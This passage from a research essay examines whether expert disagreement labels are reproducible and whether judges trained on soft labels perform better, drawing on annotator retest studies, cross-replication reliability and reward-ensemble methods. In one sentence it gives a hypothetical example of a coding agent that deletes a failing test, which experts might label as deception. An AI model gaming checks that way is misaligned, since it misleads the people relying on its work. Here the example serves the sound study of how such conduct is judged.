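A judge's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, though. At $e = 0.2$, a judge that knew everyone's settled view would match 80% of their recorded votes, while people would match their own earlier votes only 68% of the time.

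### Retests over minutes and weeks

People's ratings can appear very consistent over short gaps. Qiu, Hu and colleagues asked eight annotators to rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5 in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Each annotator saw three pairs twice in the same round, with the order of the responses reversed and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeats, 16 got the same rating for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

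Different annotators agreed least when rating meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. Five of the 24 repeated ratings of meaning changed by one point, so the average squared change was 0.21. Two different annotators were at least two points apart in 18.5% of comparisons, which adds at least $0.185 \times 4 = 0.74$ to the average squared difference between people. Changes within one person can therefore explain at most 0.21/0.74, or 28%, of the disagreement. The rest looks like stable disagreement between annotators, although 24 repeats are few and the annotators may have remembered some answers.

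A study with a longer gap had very different results. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen other people (teachers, parents and adolescents) read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 174 others, then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

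| | Alpha with other people, first round | Alpha with other people, second round | Alpha with their own first labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Non-experts | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The experts were more consistent between rounds than the non-experts, but they agreed with themselves (alpha 0.51) only a little more than they agreed with each other (alpha 0.39). If we treat alpha as a share of the variation, which is only roughly right here, about 0.39 of the variation in the experts' labels reflects views they share, 0.12 reflects lasting differences between them, and 0.49 reflects changes from one round to the next. Only about a fifth of their disagreement (0.12 out of 0.61) would then be persistent.

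This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to train on expert disagreement. But the experts chose several labels from a long list, which leaves more room for small changes than choosing between two replies. The difference between the two studies may therefore come from the task as much as from the gap.

#### Noise or learning?

Some of the changes that Markiewicz and colleagues found were probably improvements. Annotators kept only 65% of their labels on average, but the total number of technique labels fell only from 1,821 to 1,816. "Labeling" became 46% more common and "liking" 25% less common. The most frequent substitution was from "liking" to "labeling", which suggests that annotators had learned to tell a vague category from a more specific one.

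Annotators also became more certain of their answers, and the experts listed 3.3 consequences of giving in to the influence per dialogue, up from 2.3. When the researchers gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, its predictions were slightly better with the second-round labels than with the first-round ones. Part of this may be due to a session after the first round in which the organisers answered questions about the task.

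The assumption that flips are random is wrong if clinicians are learning. The simplest check is to count the flips in each direction. If four clinicians switch, two in each direction, noise is a good explanation. If clinicians across many comparisons keep switching towards gentler replies, they may have learned something or adopted a new standard. In that case the later votes are the better target, and the developer should give new clinicians some practice comparisons before collecting any labels.

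### Retests over months

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts with backgrounds in language technology or the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Of the new scores, 37.5% were the same as before, 37.5% were one point higher, and 25% were one point lower.

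The section that reports this result doesn't give the number of scores. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there could have been as few as eight scores. With only eight, the true share of unchanged scores could be anywhere from about 10% to 75%.

Requiring scores to stay the same is also a strict test for labels based on comparisons. Suppose an expert gives one proposal a 4 and another a 3, and each score later moves independently at the rates above. The first proposal would still score higher 67% of the time, the two would tie 23% of the time, and the order would reverse 9% of the time. If the first proposal had started two points ahead, the order could not reverse.

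Lin and colleagues think the experts' standards may have drifted, but small changes in both directions could equally be noise. They also collected written criteria from the experts after the original scoring. Adding these criteria to a language model that imitated each expert made it less accurate for seven of the nine, possibly because the criteria described the experts' later views. A developer who wants to know why a clinician chose a reply should ask her at the time.

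#### When the divisive items stop dividing people

For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three annotators score 1,000 texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Four months later, two of the three rescored 250 of the texts. The researchers chose 220 of these because one annotator's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The other 30 were controls with small or moderate differences between scores.

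The two annotators' new scores, given four months later, correlated with their own old ones at 0.58 and 0.42. The new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68, although the original correlations on these texts had been no higher than about 0.24.

This is probably regression to the mean, rather than a sign that the two annotators had come to share a view. Extreme disagreement on a text often arises because somebody made a one-off mistake in scoring it. When people score these texts again, the mistakes don't recur, and agreement returns to its usual level. The two annotators had a correlation of 0.63 on all 1,000 texts, so a correlation of 0.68 on rescoring is about what we would expect.

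A developer who picks the most divisive comparisons from one round of votes will make the same kind of selection. Some of those comparisons will divide a second panel much less. Calling a comparison divisive, or building a test set from such comparisons, is therefore risky without fresh votes.

Some of the Estonian disagreement may still have been real. The third annotator didn't take part in the retest, and had given 625 of the 1,000 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100, which would produce many large differences.

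Gailit and colleagues also interviewed the two who returned. Both recognised some texts, but neither remembered how they had scored them, so memory probably didn't make them look more consistent. One thought that a run of subjective texts had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one. Each person saw the texts in a different random order, so order effects like this would look like disagreement between people.

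### Habits that last and a quicker check

Even if single judgements change, annotators may have lasting habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. They used a simple classifier to identify the annotator. It was right 57% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

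The annotators differed in their choices as well as their writing, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the others and another choosing "contradiction" more often. But the classifier could also use features such as explanation length, so it may have identified annotators more by their prose than by their opinions. All the annotations came from one collection, so they don't show whether anyone would give the same label again. They do suggest that a developer can measure a clinician's general strictness from fifty votes, even if any single vote is unreliable.

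Amidei suggests a check on consistency that needs no second session. If a clinician prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. The test is rather weak when ties aren't allowed, because random answers pass it 75% of the time. Allowing ties lowers that to 48%. A clinician can also fail the test for good reasons, if a different quality decides each comparison. Amidei acknowledges that the test suits narrow criteria, such as grammar, better than overall quality.

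### Would another panel split the same way?

Ordinary agreement statistics don't answer this question, because they compare people within one panel. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, compare each vote in one panel with each vote on the same item in another:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement between the panels}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

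A low $\kappa_x$ could mean that the panels differ or that people in both panels disagree a lot among themselves. The researchers therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each panel:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X \times \text{IRR}_Y}}$$

Here IRR is the inter-rater reliability of panels $X$ and $Y$. The result approximates how strongly the two panels' average answers would correlate if both panels were very large.

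If a profession divides 70–30 on every comparison, favouring the first reply in half of them, any two members agree 58% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the reliability within a panel is only 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Members of a second panel from the same profession would agree with members of the first just as often, so $\kappa_x$ is also 0.16 and the normalised figure is 1, which means the disagreement is perfectly reproducible even though it is large.

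Wong and colleagues tried this on crowdworkers in three cities who marked the emotions they saw in short videos of faces:

| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each city | $\kappa_x$ | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

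Contentment is the worrying example, because raters within each city agreed fairly well with each other, but raters in the two cities saw contentment in different faces. A developer who collected data in only one city would have missed this difference. Psychiatrists from one hospital could likewise agree on a view that psychiatrists elsewhere don't share.

Awe is closer to ambiguous behaviour. People in the same city hardly agreed about it, but the two cities were moderately similar after adjusting for that low agreement. When agreement is this low, the normalised figure is sensitive to small changes. If the $\kappa_x$ for awe had been 0.06 instead of 0.08, the normalised value would have fallen from 0.69 to about 0.5. Wong and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, which they list as future work.

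#### Repeated collections

The best precedent for stable splits is *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023), which reanalysed nine datasets that researchers had collected more than once. In five of them, crowdworkers watched short news videos and ticked the relevant concepts, such as people or places. Fifteen workers judged each video, and the researchers repeated the task twice, at least three months apart. Agreement between workers was low each time, with an alpha between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share of workers who ticked each concept correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 between rounds.

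These results fit together because averaging removes much of the noise. If a single rater's reliability is $r$, the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of $n$ raters is

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For concepts that were organisations, alpha averaged 0.28 over the three rounds. With fifteen raters, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.86, and Inel and colleagues found correlations of 0.85 to 0.87. So the later rounds behaved like new panels from the same pool. Workers could take part more than once, which might have raised the correlations, but the correlations are close to the prediction.

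The correlations would probably be lower for comparisons chosen because they are ambiguous. A news video has some concepts that nearly everyone ticks and others that hardly anyone does, and these easy cases raise the correlation between the two rounds.

Ratings can change when the raters are different or time has passed. For the emotion videos, ratings from a further round with international raters correlated weakly with those from the three city rounds. In another dataset, people rated how similar two words were, and other raters repeated the task almost twenty years later. The correlations between the original and later ratings were still 0.84 and 0.87, but the pairs "Maradona" and "football", and "Arafat" and "peace", scored much lower the second time. Clinical standards change too, so expert labels may need an expiry date.

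For the three psychiatrists, the reliability of a single rater on active listening was between 0.30 and 0.36, depending on whether differences in strictness count as disagreement. The formula therefore predicts that the averages from a second panel of three from the same pool would have a correlation of about 0.6 with those from the first. Matching the 0.85 found for the news videos would take panels of 10 to 14 psychiatrists.

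### When the question changes

The annotators who rated pairs of AI responses judged the same pairs again the next day, this time rating meaning and form separately. They agreed much more on form (alpha = 0.61) than on meaning (0.33) or overall similarity (0.37). One pair, which Qiu and colleagues had edited to have the same layout but different content, scored 1.8 for meaning, 4.1 for form and 2.5 overall.

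We wouldn't expect the same answers to such different questions, but the result shows why an overall rating is hard to interpret. People who agree about form and meaning can still disagree overall because they weigh the two differently. Likewise, clinicians may agree about which reply is safer and which is warmer but disagree about which is better.

Smaller changes are harder to assess without an ordinary retest for comparison. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students' preferences matched only 60% of the time across two answer formats. If students are as changeable as the ten chatbot users, 68% would have matched if the format had stayed the same, so the change of format may have made little difference.

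An expert can also be more consistent on some parts of a task than on others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels were not, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same functions in each round but often started them one segment earlier or later.

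This result comes from a single reader, who had also invented the labels, so it would be unwise to generalise much from it. Something similar could still happen with transcripts of AI behaviour. An expert might read in March, and again in June, about a coding agent that deleted a failing test. They might point to the same sentence in the agent's report both times, but call it deception the first time and carelessness the second. A developer could ask experts both where the problem is and what to call it, then check separately whether each answer stays the same on a second reading.

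Shvets also found that language models repeated their labels much more consistently than the expert did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models' rounds came almost immediately after one another. GPT-5 was also very consistent in the Estonian project, where its three sets of scores correlated at about 0.98. This consistency doesn't show that a model can predict how people will disagree.

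### A crossed design for experts

None of these retests had experts compare ambiguous AI behaviour. A study that did would need every expert to judge every comparison on every date. If each expert judged different comparisons, it would be hard to tell whether an expert was strict or the replies were poor.

Suppose a developer recruits forty clinicians from one pool and randomly assigns them to two panels of twenty. Each clinician judges the same 60 comparisons without discussing them. Four weeks later, the clinicians judge the comparisons again in a new random order, with the two replies in each comparison swapped on the screen. For each clinician, a random 20 of the 60 comparisons also have a reworded question. A third panel, made up of crisis-line workers, judges the 60 comparisons once.

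Each of the four tests then has its own comparison:

- **Date:** how often clinicians repeat their choice when the question hasn't changed.
- **People:** how closely the splits in the two clinical panels match.
- **Pool:** how closely the crisis-line workers' splits match the clinicians', allowing for disagreement within each group.
- **Question:** how much less often clinicians repeat their choice when the question has changed.

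The clinicians would make 4,800 judgements. At two minutes each, about the median for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, this would take each clinician four hours. The crisis-line workers would add 1,200 judgements.

To compare two panels, the developer would calculate the share who preferred the first reply in each comparison, then correlate the 60 shares from one panel with the 60 from the other. A correlation of 1 is not a realistic goal, even if the panels come from the same pool. The table shows what to expect if the true shares are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8:

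| Clinicians per panel | Expected correlation if votes never flip | Expected correlation if $e = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Flips lower the correlation because they pull every share towards one half, which makes the comparisons look more alike. With 60 comparisons, a correlation is typically off by 0.1 or less, so the study could probably distinguish 0.73 from 0.47.

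The retest helps to explain a low correlation. Suppose the two panels of twenty correlate at 0.47. If clinicians repeat about 68% of their choices, occasion noise is enough to explain this, and asking each clinician more than once would help. If they repeat 95%, their views are firm, and it is more likely that the comparisons are all about equally divisive. The labels could then be fairly accurate, but a judge would have little to learn from them about which comparisons divide people more.

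A developer who can't afford the whole study could still add a few repeats to an ordinary collection. If 40 clinicians each judged 15 comparisons again a few weeks later, the developer could use the 600 repeats to estimate the overall repeat rate to within about four percentage points. The repeats would take each clinician another half an hour.

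## Do judges trained on soft labels judge better?

Even if a second panel would reproduce a soft label, the label is worth collecting only if it helps train a better judge. In most published comparisons, models trained on soft labels predict split votes more closely than models trained on hard labels, and they pick the majority's answer about as often. But part of their advantage on split votes follows automatically from how researchers measure it, and little of the evidence comes from experts.

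### What "better" can mean

Suppose ten clinicians compare four pairs of replies, and two judges predict the share who prefer the first reply in each pair:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Judge A | 92% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Judge B | 95% | 85% | 70% | 65% |

Both judges favour the majority's choice every time, so they tie on accuracy. They differ on everything else:

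| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Average distance from the clinicians' shares | 19 points | 4 points |
| Average prediction (the average share is 80%) | 95% | 79% |
| Surest about | Pair 4, the most divisive | Pair 1, the least divisive |

The last two rows measure different things. A hypothetical judge that assigned 80% to every pair would have exactly the right average, but it could not identify which comparisons divide clinicians. The entropy correlation, which Kohli also used, measures how well a judge identifies them.

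Calibration can also mislead if researchers check it against the majority's answer. Suppose a judge gives the majority's answer 70% whenever clinicians split 7 to 3. Its predictions match the split exactly, but its answer would be counted as correct every time, so it would look underconfident by 30 points. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) recounts that Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 against standard calibration measures for data on which annotators disagree. Checking predictions against individual votes avoids the problem.

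Some measures of distance penalise the same error less than others. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes "soft accuracy", the average overlap between the predicted and actual shares. With two options, it equals 1 minus the average distance, so Judge A scores 81% and Judge B 96%. If people are evenly divided and a judge predicts 80% for one option, its soft accuracy is 70%, but it scores more than 0.9 out of 1 on a common measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence.

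### Which gains are built in

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label on three datasets annotated by crowdworkers: ChaosNLI (sentence pairs), POPQUORN (texts rated for politeness), and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. The researchers trained a small network on features from existing models and repeated each comparison with ten random seeds.

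| | Annotators per item | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32% on the photographs and by 13% and 16% on the other two datasets, an average of about 20%. The paper mistakenly reports 32% as the average.

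We should expect soft labels to win on this measure. For annotators' shares $p$ and predictions $q$, the loss used in soft-label training is

$$\text{cross-entropy}(p, q) = \text{entropy}(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Training on soft labels minimises the KL divergence, because the cross-entropy loss differs from it only by the entropy of the shares, which doesn't depend on the model. Training on majority votes pushes the prediction towards 100%, even on an item that divides people 7 to 3. A prediction of 100% has an infinite KL divergence from that split, so the hard-label model would score worse in this comparison even if both models learned their targets perfectly.

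The accuracy result is more informative, because training on hard labels directly targets the majority's answer. Training on soft labels matched its accuracy on two datasets and beat it by 3.5 percentage points on ChaosNLI. A likely reason is that only soft labels show when another answer was almost as popular.

Entropy correlation isn't the training objective either, but it rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs, and by 24% on POPQUORN. A correlation of 0.28 is still low. Kohli's small language model reached 0.65 on ChaosNLI, so the simple network may have limited what these models could learn.

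Kohli also points out that studies of this kind usually don't compare against label smoothing. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the lower KL divergence comes from identifying which items divide people and how much comes from lower confidence on every item. Kohli's own smoothing tests suggest that at least the gain in entropy correlation requires training on real votes.

### Training language models on split votes

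Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained language models as judges on the full distribution of people's ratings. Their loss is mostly the KL divergence, with a smaller term for the most popular answer. An adversarial step also shifts each target a limited distance towards the distribution the model currently fits worst. This is meant to stop the model from overfitting to proportions estimated from only a few people's ratings.

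The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The single-label version learned only the most popular rating.

| Dataset | Who rated it | KL, single label | KL, distribution | Accuracy, single label | Accuracy, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Five annotators per pair | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | Five annotators per pair | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
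| SummEval (news summaries) | Experts and crowdworkers | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | One or more reviewers per pair | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

MT-Bench is the closest to judging AI behaviour, because reviewers compared two chatbots' answers and chose a winner or a tie. The human distributions also helped least there. In a separate set of runs, the KL divergence was 0.833 with single labels and 0.831 with distributions but without the adversarial step. Adding that step lowered it to 0.675, so it produced nearly all of the improvement.

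This is probably because many of the "distributions" were single votes, which are just hard labels. Only 961 of MT-Bench's 1,814 distinct comparisons have more than one human judgement. When a model is overconfident, the adversarial step moves the target away from certainty, so here it may have worked much like label smoothing.

GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, picked the most popular answer on MT-Bench more often than the trained judge did (68.5%), but its KL divergence was 2.48. A few extremely confident mistakes can produce a KL divergence that high, because the measure penalises them very heavily. The small trained judge is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know how people divide, though GPT-4o is better for predicting the majority's verdict.

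#### Rewarding a model for matching the votes

In the work above, the probabilities come from the model's internal scores for each answer. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had a 7-billion-parameter model write out a probability for each answer, and used reinforcement learning to reward probabilities close to the share of annotators who chose that answer. They multiplied the reward by a weight that grows with disagreement, so that the model would learn more from divisive items.

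They tested the method on ChaosNLI and on two emotion datasets with 5 to 12 annotators per item. Distance here is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the predictions and votes don't overlap at all:

| | ChaosNLI distance | ChaosNLI accuracy | GoEmotions distance | GoEmotions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.681 | 36.1% |
| Rewarded for the majority's answer | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.542 | 59.5% |
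| Rewarded for matching shares | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.449 | 61.1% |
| The same, with extra weight on disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.465 | 60.0% |

On ChaosNLI, training a model on majority labels made it more accurate but worse at predicting how people divide than it was before any training. It got worse mainly on ambiguous items. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, the majority-trained model scored 0.97 on the clearest items and 0.69 on the most ambiguous ones, where the untrained model scored 0.84. This is strong evidence against using majority votes to train a judge of ambiguous behaviour, although the items were sentence pairs rather than examples of AI behaviour.

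The improvement was smaller on MSP-Podcast, a collection of emotional speech, where the distance fell from 0.580 with majority labels to 0.544 with the full method.

The extra weight on disagreement probably does less than Wu and colleagues intend. For each item, their training algorithm takes the rewards for several of the model's answers, subtracts the average and divides by the spread. Every answer to an item has the same weight, so the weight cancels out in the division. Only items on which people agreed almost completely, whose weight is close to zero, lose their influence. The small differences between the last two rows may come from dropping those items or from chance.

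One of the paper's examples shows how a prediction can improve and still be wrong. Of the people who read one pair of sentences, 45% said the first sentence implied the second, 38% said it contradicted it, and 17% said neither. The untrained model put 100% on contradiction. After training, it put 30% on contradiction and 50% on "neither", the least popular answer. The overlap with people's votes rose from 38% to 67% because the model had learned that people would disagree, but not which answers they would choose.

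### What lawyers preferred

The most relevant evidence on expert labels comes from Kurniawan and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. They tested 14 training methods on six datasets, four labelled by experts and two by crowdworkers.

Training on soft labels and training on every annotator's vote as a separate example did best overall. These are the two simplest ways to keep disagreement, and each beat majority voting in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. With Llama 3, the larger of the models tested, separate votes did better than soft labels on two datasets. Training the soft-label model for just as long didn't close the gap.

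One of the datasets contains about 11,000 requests for help sent to Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers marked which of 33 areas of law, such as neighbourhood disputes or housing, applied to each request. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45. The researchers attribute this to the lawyers' different specialisms and years of experience.

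Eighteen lawyers then compared the trained models' outputs. A lawyer read a request and marked the relevant areas of law, so that she had formed her own view first. She then saw two models' lists of areas, with probabilities, and said which was more accurate. She could also choose both or neither. The lawyers made about 1,200 of these judgements, and the researchers turned them into a score for each method:

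| Training method | Rank with RoBERTa (small) | Score | Rank with Llama 3 (large) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 5th of 13 | 0.095 | 1st of 13 | 0.130 |
| Majority vote | 8th | 0.076 | 4th | 0.092 |
| Every vote separately | 6th | 0.085 | 8th | 0.070 |

If we read these scores as Bradley–Terry strengths, they imply that lawyers would prefer soft labels to majority votes about 59% of the time with Llama 3 and 56% with RoBERTa. These advantages are small, and each pair of methods had only about eight direct judgements per model, so the exact ranks are unreliable. Training on each vote separately should give a model much the same target as soft labels, yet it came eighth with Llama 3, which is another reason for caution.

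Soft labels came first with Llama 3 even though they had done worse than majority votes on the two automatic measures that count only the majority's answer. Across all 13 methods, the correlation between one of those measures and the lawyers' scores was 0.002. A developer who picked a Llama 3 model by its agreement with the majority would have learned nothing about which outputs the lawyers preferred. The soft measures had higher correlations, up to 0.54, but with so few methods none was statistically significant.

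Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that entropy correlation is a poor measure, because it had little relation to the lawyers' preferences with either model. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion for a judge that has to find divisive cases. Each lawyer saw two outputs for one request at a time, so she couldn't tell whether a model was more uncertain about the requests that divided her colleagues. They also asked the lawyers which output was more accurate, not which better predicted how lawyers would disagree.

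MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026) acknowledges that the comparison used a single private dataset, so other researchers can't repeat it and the result might not hold in other fields. The models' task was to sort people's legal problems, not to judge an AI's behaviour.

### Reading a probability from an untrained judge

A developer could skip the training and use the probabilities that a language model already produces. Suppose a judge scores two replies from 1 to 9. For the first reply, it gives 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8. For the second, it gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 6. The replies tie if the developer uses the most likely score, which is 7 for both, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

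Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking its most likely score in 92 of 120 tests. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers, averaging raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 83.2% and cut its mean squared error against people's average votes from 0.145 to 0.097. Averaging takes almost no extra work, so it is probably worth doing with any judge that reports probabilities.

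Asking the judge to reason first often makes its probabilities worse. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the typical spread of its scores on another benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Bai and colleagues had the same problem with labels from a model that reasoned step by step. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's most accurate setting used reasoning, with 87.3% accuracy and a squared error of 0.136. Without reasoning, and with a five-point scale, its accuracy was 85.8%, but its squared error fell to 0.087.

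Untrained judges are much worse at identifying which comparisons people disagree on. On the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human judgements, the spread of GPT-4o's answers correlated only 0.19 to 0.27 with the spread of people's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was about zero when it simply picked the better answer. On HelpSteer2, whose raters were crowdworkers, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness and about zero for verbosity.

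Newer models still have this difficulty. In August 2026, Lail asked a commercial model to predict the votes on ChaosNLI. Its predictions were about three times as far from the human vote shares as two groups of 50 annotators were from each other. This error is equivalent to misplacing roughly a quarter of the votes, yet the model's stated confidence averaged over 90 out of 100. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also describes earlier research in which language models' distributions only partly matched human disagreement, and the match varied between models.

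#### How much does training add?

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared trained judges with untrained ones, including untrained judges corrected by temperature scaling. This simple correction divides all of a judge's log-odds by one number, chosen using labelled examples. If the number is 2, a prediction of 95% becomes 81%.

Their labels were simulated. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of chatbot answers while playing randomly chosen personas, and the share of its votes served as the soft label. One judge learned from 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. Another learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 comparisons with one vote each, using the Brier score as its reward. The table shows the mean squared error against the simulated shares, with agreement with the majority in brackets:

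| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, probabilities read directly | 0.116 (81%) | 0.178 (74%) |
| Untrained, with temperature scaling | 0.084 (81%) | 0.117 (74%) |
| Trained on soft labels | 0.097 (83%) | 0.114 (83%) |
| Trained on single votes with the Brier reward | 0.076 (87%) | 0.089 (86%) |

Temperature scaling achieved about 80% of the best reduction in error for Gemma and about 70% for Qwen. For Gemma, it beat training on soft labels. The judge trained on single votes did best, which fits the earlier advice to spread votes over many comparisons. But that judge also used a different training method, so the spread of votes may not be the reason. The experiment had no judge trained on majority votes, so it can't show whether soft labels are better than hard ones.

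Temperature scaling can achieve a low squared error, but when there are two options it can't change which comparisons a judge is surest about, because it divides all the log-odds by the same number. Halving Judge A's log-odds would reduce its average prediction from 95% to 82%, close to the clinicians' 80%, but the judge would still be surest about pair 4, which divided the clinicians most. This correction may be good enough for a developer who only wants sensible probabilities on average, but a developer who wants to know which replies divide clinicians needs a judge that has learned something about their disagreements.

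### Whose disagreement did these models learn?

| Study | Source of the labels | What the models judged | Soft labels against hard ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Sentence pairs, politeness, photographs | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Annotators and reviewers, with some experts for summaries | Sentence pairs, summaries, chatbot answers | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Crowdworkers and other annotators | Sentence pairs, emotions | Yes |
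| Kurniawan and colleagues | Lawyers, other experts and crowdworkers | Legal problems, offensive language, moral sentiment, sentence pairs | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | A language model playing personas | Chatbot answers | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Reviewers and crowdworkers, for testing only | Chatbot answers | No, the judges were untrained |

None of these studies trained a judge on experts' disagreement about AI conduct. The work on chatbot answers comes closest, but its reviewers chose the better answer to questions on subjects like writing and maths, rather than judging whether a model had deceived someone or mishandled a crisis.

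Training on every crowdworker's vote may not be enough to teach a model where people disagree. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained this way hardly distinguished divisive pairs from the rest. This may be because MultiPref had only four votes per pair, compared with 100 in ChaosNLI. People's reasons for preferring a long chatbot answer may also be harder to learn than the ambiguities of two short sentences.

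A developer with a panel of clinicians could test this by training three copies of the same judge, one on majority votes, one on smoothed majority votes, and one on the share of clinicians who preferred each response. The developer would then need to apply temperature scaling to all three, using comparisons held out from training. If the third judge still did better at ranking new comparisons by how much they divide clinicians, the improvement would have to come from the clinicians' disagreement, since the other two judges would have had the same chance to become less confident.

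## Should a judge learn one average or several experts' views?

A judge can match a panel's average perfectly and still follow a standard that no expert holds. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had three different but individually consistent outlooks, and none of the psychiatrists practised the average of the three.

Suppose half of a panel wants replies to a distressed user to ask about suicide plainly, and the other half wants them to begin gently. They score three replies from 1 to 5:

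| | Direct reply | Gentle reply | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the panel | 5 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Second half of the panel | 2 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

A judge trained on the averages ranks the compromise first, although no clinician would choose it. That may be fine if they could all accept it. But if the compromise only hints at the question, half the clinicians may think it avoids the subject and the other half may still find it too abrupt.

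Shares work better here. Each of the three pairs divides the panel evenly, so a judge trained on shares would give 50% every time, showing that the panel disagrees. But shares don't record who disagrees with whom. If ten clinicians split 7 to 3 on two comparisons, the minority may be the same three people both times or a different three each time. A chatbot that follows the majority would satisfy seven clinicians twice and three never in the first case, and four twice and six once in the second. Over hundreds of comparisons, it might repeatedly overrule everyone trained in one school of therapy, and the labels would be the same as if the minority kept changing.

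### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small ensemble. Each reward function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted share for the first response is the total weight of the functions that score it higher:

$$\hat p = \sum_j \alpha_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[r_j(\text{first}) > r_j(\text{second})\bigr]$$

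The bracket is 1 if the first response scores higher and 0 otherwise. An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model, is at most $\varepsilon$.

Here are two reward functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

| Comparison | Function 1 (0.7) | Function 2 (0.3) | Predicted share for the first | Clinicians' share |
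|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or gentle | Direct | Gentle | 0.7 | 0.7 |
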